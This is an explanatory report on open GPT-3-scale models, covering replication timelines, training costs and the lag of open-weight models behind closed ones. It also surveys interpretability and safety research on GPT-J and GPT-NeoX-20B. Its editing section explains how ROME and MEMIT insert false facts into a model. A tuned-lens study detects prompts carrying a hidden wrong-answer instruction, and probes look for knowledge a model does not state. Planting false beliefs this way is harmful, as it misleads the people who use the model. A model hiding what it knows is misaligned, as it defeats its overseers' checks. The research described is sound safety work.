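Zeng, Liu and colleagues wrote the most about safety. They acknowledged that people could use the model for fraud, propaganda and harassment, but argued that restricting access would not prevent harm, because only governments and large companies could afford to train such models and nobody could guarantee that those organizations would behave well. They also argued that outsiders needed access to a model to study its faults and learn to detect its text. This is close to EleutherAI's argument, and it supports a more open release than the team made. The team also wrote that it did not "anticipate any hazardous outputs", which is hard to reconcile with its list of misuses.

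The team tested GLM-130B for bias and toxicity, and it produced less toxic text than GPT-3. The team suggested that learning from two languages had weakened the stereotypes of each. But CrowS-Pairs, one of the bias tests, is based on American categories of discrimination, and the team acknowledged that it had no test for biases specific to Chinese.

The PanGu-α team removed web documents containing more than three of 724 words it considered sensitive. YaLM-100B had the fewest restrictions of these large models, but Yandex's Hugging Face page for it is three short paragraphs that give no test scores and don't mention bias or misuse.

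### Attention and use abroad

Press coverage did not reliably indicate which models people could use. English-language news outlets covered WuDao 2.0 although its largest model had no paper. VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap* described WuDao 2.0 as part of a trend of countries asserting their AI capabilities.

Use is hard to measure because Hugging Face does not track downloads of YaLM-100B. GLM-130B had 7,677 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project, by March 2025. Ecosyste.ms lists 3,755 for YaLM-100B. These figures suggest more interest in GLM-130B despite its stricter terms, but they do not show how many people ran either model or where they lived.

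In March 2023 the GLM-130B team introduced ChatGLM, a chat model based on GLM-130B, and released ChatGLM-6B, a small version that needed only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. Zhipu AI has since extended the series to GLM-5.1.

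## How long did it take to replicate GPT-3, and did the replicas match it?

OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. EleutherAI released its first open model, GPT-Neo, about ten months later, but it had less than 2% of GPT-3's parameters. The first model of GPT-3's full size that anyone could download came out 25 months after the paper. How long replication took therefore depends on whether a replica must have the same size, the same training compute, the same test scores or freely available weights.

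### Size, compute and access

The training compute in the table comes from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 100% |
| GPT-J | 12 | 6 billion | 400 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 5% |
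| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 | 18% |
| OPT-175B | 23 | 175 billion | 300 billion (planned) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 100% |
| BLOOM | 25 | 176 billion | At least 325 billion | At least 3.4 × 10^23 | At least 109% |
| GLM-130B | 26 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.12 × 10^23 | 99% |

OPT-175B was the first released model to match GPT-3 in size and compute, but Meta gave it only to approved applicants. The first models above 100 billion parameters that anyone could download were YaLM-100B, in June 2022, and BLOOM, in July.

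YaLM-100B is missing from the table because Yandex's page for it gives the amount of training text in terabytes, not tokens. Its training compute can still be roughly estimated from the 1.25 million GPU-hours it used. To reach 10^23 operations, about a third of GPT-3's total, each GPU had to average only 22 trillion operations a second. EleutherAI's GPUs, of the same type, ran at 117 trillion with GPT-NeoX-20B, so YaLM-100B very probably exceeded 10^23 operations.

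### Twenty-three months or seven?

Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed study of how long replication took. He spent about 500 hours examining nine models and consulted some 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier counts a model as a replica if its developers trained it from scratch with an identical design and its scores on the same tests differ by no more than 2%. He uses a looser term, "GPT-3-like", for any dense text-predicting model trained with at least 10^23 operations. BLOOM and GLM-130B meet only the looser definition. OPT-175B is the only replica he found, and it appeared 23 months after GPT-3.

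OPT-175B only just qualifies as a replica of GPT-3 under Cottier's 2% limit. He calculated that its accuracy, averaged over 14 tests, was about 2% below GPT-3's. He calls the limit somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. With a 1% limit, he would have found no replica. His list of GPT-3-like models that anyone could download is also unreliable, since it includes GLM-130B, which required an application, and leaves out YaLM-100B.

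The study's other figure, seven months, is the time from the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. DeepMind did not publish the results for another year. The 23-month figure is measured to publication, not the end of training. Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Both intervals also probably start after OpenAI had finished training GPT-3, which Cottier's best guess dates to October 2019 or earlier. By that estimate, DeepMind finished training its model about 14 months after OpenAI did, and Meta about 27 months after.

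DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers it needed, but according to Cottier, it and Google did not know how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably scaling improved them. He estimates that publicity about GPT-3 sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor, including donated computing time and free software. This supports Connor Leahy's argument that OpenAI spread the technology mainly by publishing its paper. But Cottier estimates that without that paper and the earlier work on scaling laws, somebody else would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

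### What a GPT-3 cost to train

Cottier estimated the cost of both models in dollars. The brackets contain the ranges in which he was 90% confident the true figure lay.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
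| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware explains much of the fall. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 GPUs, while Meta used A100s, which are up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent. Meta also had free software for splitting a large model across many GPUs.

Cottier's general model of the cost of a training run is:

cost = operations × list price per operation × discount ÷ utilisation

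The list price is for a rented GPU that always runs at its theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and the discount is the fraction of the list price the developer pays. Cottier assumed that owning the hardware cut the price to 0.3 of the list price.

Suppose a developer wanted to repeat GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations on A100s in 2022. Google's list price worked out at about $0.0026 per 10^15 operations, or $820,000 for the whole run. Two of Cottier's scenarios show how far the real bill could differ:

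- **A leading laboratory** owns its GPUs and reaches 50% utilisation, so the final run costs about $490,000. If experiments double the compute, the project costs about $1 million.
- **A less experienced team** rents GPUs for a year at 0.63 of the list price and reaches 30% utilisation, so the final run costs $1.7 million. If it needs five times as much compute overall, the project costs $8.6 million.

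Cottier considers compute the most important obstacle and expertise the second, but the two are hard to separate because a team can make up for some lack of skill with money. He estimates that a typical project spends 16 times as much on total compute as on salaries, with a range of three to 81 times. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000. As far as he could tell, every GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one. BigScience included Hugging Face and also had a French grant of computing time worth about €3 million.

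Cottier's estimate of $1.7 million for OPT-175B's final training run is probably too low. It is based on 33 days of training on 992 GPUs, at about $2.16 per GPU-hour. But hardware failures and restarts stretched the run to 63 days, and at the same hourly price the cluster would have cost about $3.2 million. The $6 million total for the project is high enough to cover the difference, although it rests on a rough assumption that a whole project uses about three times the compute of its final run. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimated that experiments, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled OPT-175B's carbon emissions.

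### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier knew of one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX project, and writes that it "has not succeeded". The project did not replicate GPT-3, but EleutherAI trained the largest model it thought its hardware allowed, and did not try to train a 175-billion-parameter model and fail.

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 76 days on 96 GPUs from CoreWeave, finishing in late January 2022. Training GPT-3 took 5.6 times as many operations, so a full replica would have needed about 420 days at the same pace. If EleutherAI had trained a full replica instead, starting on the same date, it would have finished in early 2023, months after BLOOM came out.

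Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group would probably have fully replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance at 40–50%.

Cottier estimates that the shortage of open-source training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months and the lack of a ready-made dataset by another four weeks. Copying settings from the GPT-3 paper saved about one month.

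Some members may also have been reluctant to train a larger model, since Black and colleagues listed faster progress in AI capabilities among the risks of their release. Members with that concern had little reason to look for a second sponsor, especially if 20 billion parameters were enough for the safety research they had in mind. Still, remarks by Sid Black, the model's main builder, suggest that he would have trained a larger one if he had had more hardware.

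### Did OPT-175B match GPT-3?

Meta's researchers tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, copying OpenAI's prompts where they could. Zhang and colleagues report that, without demonstrations in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It did better on a test of word meanings, and both families of models gave erratic results on three other tasks. These counts add up to 17, and the paper names only two tasks on which OPT did worse, a set of hard science questions called ARC Challenge and a reading test called MultiRC, so the correct number is probably two.

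One of those two defeats, on MultiRC, is doubtful because Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it ran OpenAI's own model through the API. The two companies had probably measured different things. The team left MultiRC and the word-meaning test out of its averages because each seemed to favour one model over the other.

Some of the tests were also very small. One had 56 questions, so a single answer changed the score by 1.8 percentage points, nearly the whole margin Cottier allowed a replica.

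Zhang and colleagues describe their few-shot results inconsistently. In the main text, they write that OPT models performed about as well as GPT-3 models on average when the prompt contained demonstrations, but in the caption to the chart of the same results, they write that OPT lags behind. They suspect that their method differed from OpenAI's here too. OPT-175B's performance was therefore close to that of GPT-3 in the 2020 paper, and possibly a little weaker with demonstrations.

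By the time Meta released OPT-175B, however, OpenAI was selling a better product, InstructGPT. Introduced in early 2022, it consisted of versions of GPT-3 further trained on examples of people following instructions and on human ratings of the model's answers. OPT-175B had no such training. When a user gave it a direct instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself and got stuck in loops. Researchers could use OPT-175B to reproduce experiments on the original GPT-3, but it was a poor substitute for the models OpenAI's customers were using.

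### BLOOM and independent tests

BLOOM used more compute than GPT-3 but did much worse on English tests in the GLM-130B team's comparison. A likely reason is that only 30% of BLOOM's training text was in English. If tokens were divided in about the same proportion, BLOOM was trained on roughly 100 billion English tokens, perhaps a third as many as GPT-3. The English tests also didn't measure its ability in its other 45 languages. BLOOM was only a loose replica of GPT-3, though it was similar in size, compute and design.

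In all these comparisons, developers tested their own models. In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University published HELM, an independent evaluation that gave 30 language models the same tests under the same conditions. The most accurate was text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned descendants of GPT-3, and the open models trailed the best closed ones.

### The Chinchilla result

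In March 2022 DeepMind showed that GPT-3 had been an inefficient model to copy. Its researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their loss, or prediction error:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The shortage of text added about four times as much to GPT-3's loss as its limited size did, so OpenAI would have done better to train a smaller model on more text.

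Cottier used the formula to find the model that would match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute. It would have about 15 billion parameters, train on about 1.17 trillion tokens, and need about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's total. DeepMind tested the principle with Chinchilla, which clearly outperformed Gopher using the same amount of compute and a quarter of the parameters.

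In DeepMind's experiments, the best balance between training data and model size was about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and OPT-175B were trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, BLOOM on about two and GLM-130B on three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that models like theirs might be undertrained, but they had finished OPT-175B before DeepMind published its results. GPT-NeoX-20B was close to DeepMind's ratio, at 24 tokens per parameter, although EleutherAI had chosen the model's size because of a shortage of GPUs.

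The formula predicts a loss of 2.04 for GPT-NeoX-20B, very close to GPT-3's 2.00. The two models' test scores were further apart, especially on the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own training text, and models with similar average loss can differ greatly in how many facts they remember. Cottier gives a similar warning about his 15-billion-parameter estimate.

Developers have since trained models on far more text relative to their size than GPT-3. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* found that the number of training tokens per parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold each year since 2022, and that recent models had 20 times the ratio DeepMind recommended. A small model trained on this much text costs more to make than an equally capable model that follows DeepMind's ratio, but it is cheaper to run.

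### How far behind are open models now?

OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, while the equivalent gap today is a few months. Researchers now compare an open model with closed ones by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score, and they rarely ask whether the open model copies a particular closed one.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months, using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it found that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

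The gap is wider on some skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cybersecurity skills was GLM-5.3, from the company that had paid for GLM-130B's training. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI measured a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

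Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests from spring 2026, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The paper suggests that developers of open models train on public questions or tune their models to do well on them. It also notes that private tests may be biased against open models, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese open models on other companies' servers, where faulty software can lower the scores. By the paper's measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

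The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index designed to compare models over several years. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

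These numbers rise by one every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. He compares only models the public could use. Closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and DeepMind with Gopher.

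## What safety and interpretability research was done on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B?

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were weaker than GPT-3, but researchers could record and change all their weights and activations. From 2022, teams at universities and Google used them to study where a language model stores facts, what its middle layers compute, and whether it holds information that its answers do not show. EleutherAI had released the models partly to help such safety research. Outsiders published much of the early work, and in October 2022 Phang and colleagues still described EleutherAI's own interpretability research as unpublished.

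### Tracing a fact through the layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which part of a model supplies a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model repeatedly on one incomplete sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally. The software saves the list of numbers that represents each token at each layer.
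2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" before they reach the first layer. The model loses most of the information about which landmark the sentence names, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the software adds the same noise but puts back one saved list, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that list carried the missing information.

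The third run gives a score for each list:

effect = probability of "Seattle" with the list restored − probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the probability of "Seattle" for this sentence was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted one. If restoring a list brought the probability back to 40%, its effect would be 39.9 percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of where the fact passes through the model.

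Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a list near the end of the sentence helped, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. Unexpectedly, restoring a single list in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped, recovering 8.7 points on average. At that token, the feed-forward networks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward networks recall facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

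Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, although these models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL and a slightly different internal structure. Attention in the first few layers mattered more in these two models than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest this is because a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name more quickly.

### Rewriting facts

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix of weights in a feed-forward network as a lookup table. The matrix turns a key (a list of numbers standing for the subject) into a value (a list of numbers standing for what the model has learned about it).

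Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes the key, averaging over many short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the matrix so that the key produces this value:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the desired value and the value W currently gives. C, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys this layer usually receives. Including C limits the damage to other facts stored in the same matrix.

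The team inserted 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. After the edit, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt used different words. It still preferred the right answer for similar subjects, such as other landmarks, in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new facts, but GPT-J then preferred the right answer for similar subjects in only 10.3% of cases.

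ROME edits facts in one direction only. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a second edit is needed to change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Fifteen volunteers compared text from edited models and judged ROME's output more consistent with the new fact than the output of a more cautious form of fine-tuning, but slightly less fluent.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, divides each change among several layers, six of them in GPT-J. In each layer it looks for the matrix that best fits the old and new facts together:

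change to W = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys for all the new facts, and R contains the differences between the wanted and current values. C again stands for the existing keys, but multiplied by a user-chosen weight. A larger weight preserves old facts better but makes new ones harder to insert. The table shows the results of 10,000 edits.

| Model and method | Prefers the new answer | Also with a reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
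|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, unedited | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

Each test compares two answers, so ROME's scores of about 50% are no better than guessing. ROME made the 10,000 edits one after another, which ruined the model. Fine-tuning was much better than ROME at inserting the new facts but slightly worse at leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours. GPT-J fitted on one 48-gigabyte workstation GPU and GPT-NeoX-20B needed two, so a university group could afford the experiment.

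MEMIT works less well when edits are made over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J in sequence, using 2,000 examples for MEMIT. The edits increasingly affected other facts, and eventually the model's performance collapsed. The model withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME, where a single bad edit could disable it, but some of the MEMIT edits failed.

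The methods nevertheless became standard points of comparison. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention, and *CaseEdit* (2025) still describes MEMIT among its methods.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had successfully edited the layers they had identified by tracing, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. But they had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues, at Google and the University of North Carolina, made the comparison for each fact individually.

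"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then tried to overwrite each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

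ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success on reworded prompts and similar subjects, used other editing methods, or switched to GPT-2 XL. They also designed tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. In the most favourable case, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation.

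Their explanation is that tracing shows which numbers carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. A change in one layer may override what other layers add. The maps of GPT-J may therefore be accurate but no help in choosing where to edit. A successful edit is also weaker evidence that a map is accurate than Meng and colleagues had assumed.

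This matters for safety because a common hope for interpretability is that finding the source of a bad behaviour will let people remove it there. Hase and colleagues showed that finding the source does not by itself establish this, though they did not rule it out, since they tested only simple facts in two fairly small models.

### Reading the layers in between

Another line of work tries to turn a model's intermediate calculations into words. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist described a simple way to do this for GPT-2, the "logit lens", in the post *interpreting GPT*. A model's last step converts the final list of numbers for a token into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the lists from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there.

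The results often made sense. Early layers typically produced nonsense or a word of the right general kind, and later layers improved on it. In one test, the text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which calls GPT-3 "an autoregressive language model". After the fragment "aut", GPT-2's earlier layers predicted "oreceptor", and later ones predicted the correct "oregressive".

The logit lens worked badly on EleutherAI's models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that it gave no interpretable output for the larger GPT-Neo model before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input word. Different layers represent information in different ways, and the model's final step, which the lens applies to every layer, works only on the last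 layer's representation.

Belrose and colleagues added a translation for each layer and called the result the tuned lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer, and A and b are a matrix and a list learned for that layer. Training adjusts A and b to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, without changing the model. Learning the translations for a whole model takes less than an hour on one eight-GPU server. The team tested models of up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did.

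A learned translation might rely on patterns that the model does not use. To check for this, the team found the features that most influenced the lens in a small model and erased them from the model's calculations. Features with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The team then tried the lens on problems closer to safety. When a prompt contained wrong demonstrations, two GPT-Neo models and a small version of BLOOM were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Other researchers had already seen this with the logit lens. The pattern suggests that a model can compute a better answer midway and then repeat the errors in its prompt.

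In another experiment, the team gave a 12-billion-parameter model prompts containing a hidden instruction to print a wrong answer. On five of nine tasks, the tuned lens's sequence of guesses across the layers separated these prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. An existing method that looked only at a middle layer did equally well on those five tasks, beat the tuned lens on two others, and lost on one.

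### Looking for hidden knowledge

A model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, even if it has learned enough to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. They tried to find it without using any correct answers, since people may one day need to check models on questions they cannot answer themselves.

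Their method starts from pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The software records the model's internal numbers for both. It subtracts the average for all statements ending in "Yes" from one group and the average for all those ending in "No" from the other, so that the last word does not give the difference away. It then trains a small formula, called a probe, to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true. The probe has to minimise this loss:

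loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part penalizes indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0 + 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81.

The probe answered 61.7% of questions correctly on GPT-J, averaged over ten question sets where guessing would score 50%. Asking GPT-J directly gave 53.2%, or 56.0% after a correction for its bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 78.1%, more than twice as far above chance as the first probe. GPT-J was the weakest of the six models tested. The first probe averaged 71.2% across the five models that had not seen the test questions in training, compared with 67.2% for asking directly.

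The most promising result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When a prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model. The method also cannot identify which of its two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

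Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged the central idea that few features besides truth would fit the loss. Their 2023 paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question fits it perfectly. For example, a probe can give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question containing the letter "z", and the reverse to every other question. This probe is always fully confident and its two probabilities always add up to 1, so its loss is zero even though it has nothing to do with truth.

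The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and tried to use probes to tell which reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed". In a more realistic test, they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

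The second test points to a serious safety problem, because a model may represent what a person believes as clearly as what is true. The experiments used DeepMind's Chinchilla and two versions of Google's T5, not GPT-J, but the proof applies to any model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to improve the method but accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

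### Memorised text and frequent numbers

EleutherAI had published the Pile, so researchers could compare its models' output with their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models and GPT-J the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether the model continued it word for word.

Larger models memorised more. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results almost perfectly. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing predictable text, the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the difference must come from GPT-Neo having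 seen the text in training.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J could recite at least 1% of the whole Pile. The 40% figure applies only to their sample, which deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. Such recitation is a privacy risk if the training text contains personal details, and it makes copyright disputes harder to avoid. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) found a much smaller effect of model size in two small GPT-Neo models fine-tuned on duplicated text. The larger model memorised 43% of that text and the smaller one 40%.

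In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested whether models reason about numbers or rely on familiar ones. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, then gave GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models arithmetic problems. The models did far better with common numbers. In some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which may make the sums easier, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a high average score on arithmetic is clearly a poor guide to how a model will do with unfamiliar numbers.

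GPT-J does more than recall sums it has seen. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J and two newer models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, one of which repeats every ten numbers, like the last digit. The models add by combining these positions, much as someone adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. A model could have a general method like this and still add less reliably when it has rarely seen the numbers involved.

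*TruthfulQA*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021), tested whether language models answer truthfully, using 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common myth or misunderstanding. Larger models were generally less truthful, and GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. A plausible reason is that larger models imitate human text better, including its errors. The result does not mean that larger models know less, because it concerns models that only predict text and the questions were chosen to expose this weakness.

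### Work that made models more capable or cheaper

Researchers outside safety also used the weights. Meta's *Toolformer* (Schick and colleagues, 2023) taught GPT-J to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. GPT-J first inserted tool requests into ordinary text. Software kept the requests whose results made the following words easier to predict, and the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the text containing them. With these tools, GPT-J beat the much larger GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems.

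Microsoft's *ZeroQuant* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) stored the numbers in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B with less precision, and the models ran up to about five times as efficiently with similar accuracy. Models that are cheaper to run help academic laboratories, companies and spammers, so it is hard to count such work for or against safety. It does show that EleutherAI could not restrict its models to the research it had in mind. The papers that introduced the editing methods ROME and MEMIT both warned that people could also use them to insert false information.

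### Why Pythia replaced the older models

In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained with the same code on data from the Pile in the same order. The older models were less suitable for studying the effect of size because they differ in other ways. GPT-J differs from GPT-Neo in the design of its layers, and GPT-NeoX-20B also divides text into tokens differently. A researcher therefore cannot be sure that size explains a difference in behavior between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

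Pythia also made it easier to study how models change during training. GPT-NeoX-20B came with about 150 checkpoints, but only for one size of model. Belrose and colleagues used 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of the largest Pythia model to find out when it had learned to answer each question. They found that questions that took longer to learn tended to need more layers before the model settled on an answer.

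*Pythia* (2023) used the checkpoints to extend Razeghi's study. For each checkpoint, it counted how often a number had appeared in the training data up to that point and compared this with the model's accuracy on problems containing that number. The link between frequency and accuracy emerged only in the larger models. Razeghi and colleagues had three finished models, so they could not have seen how the link developed.

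Researchers kept using GPT-J after the first editing papers, and later editing papers that tested it could compare their results directly with the earlier ones. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) tested GPT-J alongside a LLaMA model and kept the settings the MEMIT team had chosen for it two years earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used GPT-J in 2025, alongside a Pythia model.

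### How much research did the releases enable?

The studies differed in what they needed from EleutherAI, and an API would have been enough for some of them.

| Research | What it required | Would an API have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, ROME and MEMIT | Weights | No |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Weights | No |
| Probes for hidden knowledge | Weights | No |
| Memorisation | Training text and the model's output | Yes, if the developer had published the text |
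| Number frequency and arithmetic | Training text and the model's output | Yes, if the developer had published the text |
| *TruthfulQA* | The model's output | Yes |
| *Toolformer* | A way to fine-tune the model | Possibly, if the API offered fine-tuning |
| Changes during training | Checkpoints and training text | No |

Public access to the training data, the Pile, made the clearest difference to this research. OpenAI had not published the training text for GPT-2 or GPT-3, so nobody outside the company could have studied memorisation and number frequency in those models in the same way. Access to the weights alone would not have been enough. Belrose and colleagues needed help from a member of Meta's team to fit the tuned lens to OPT, because Meta had not published the held-out text.

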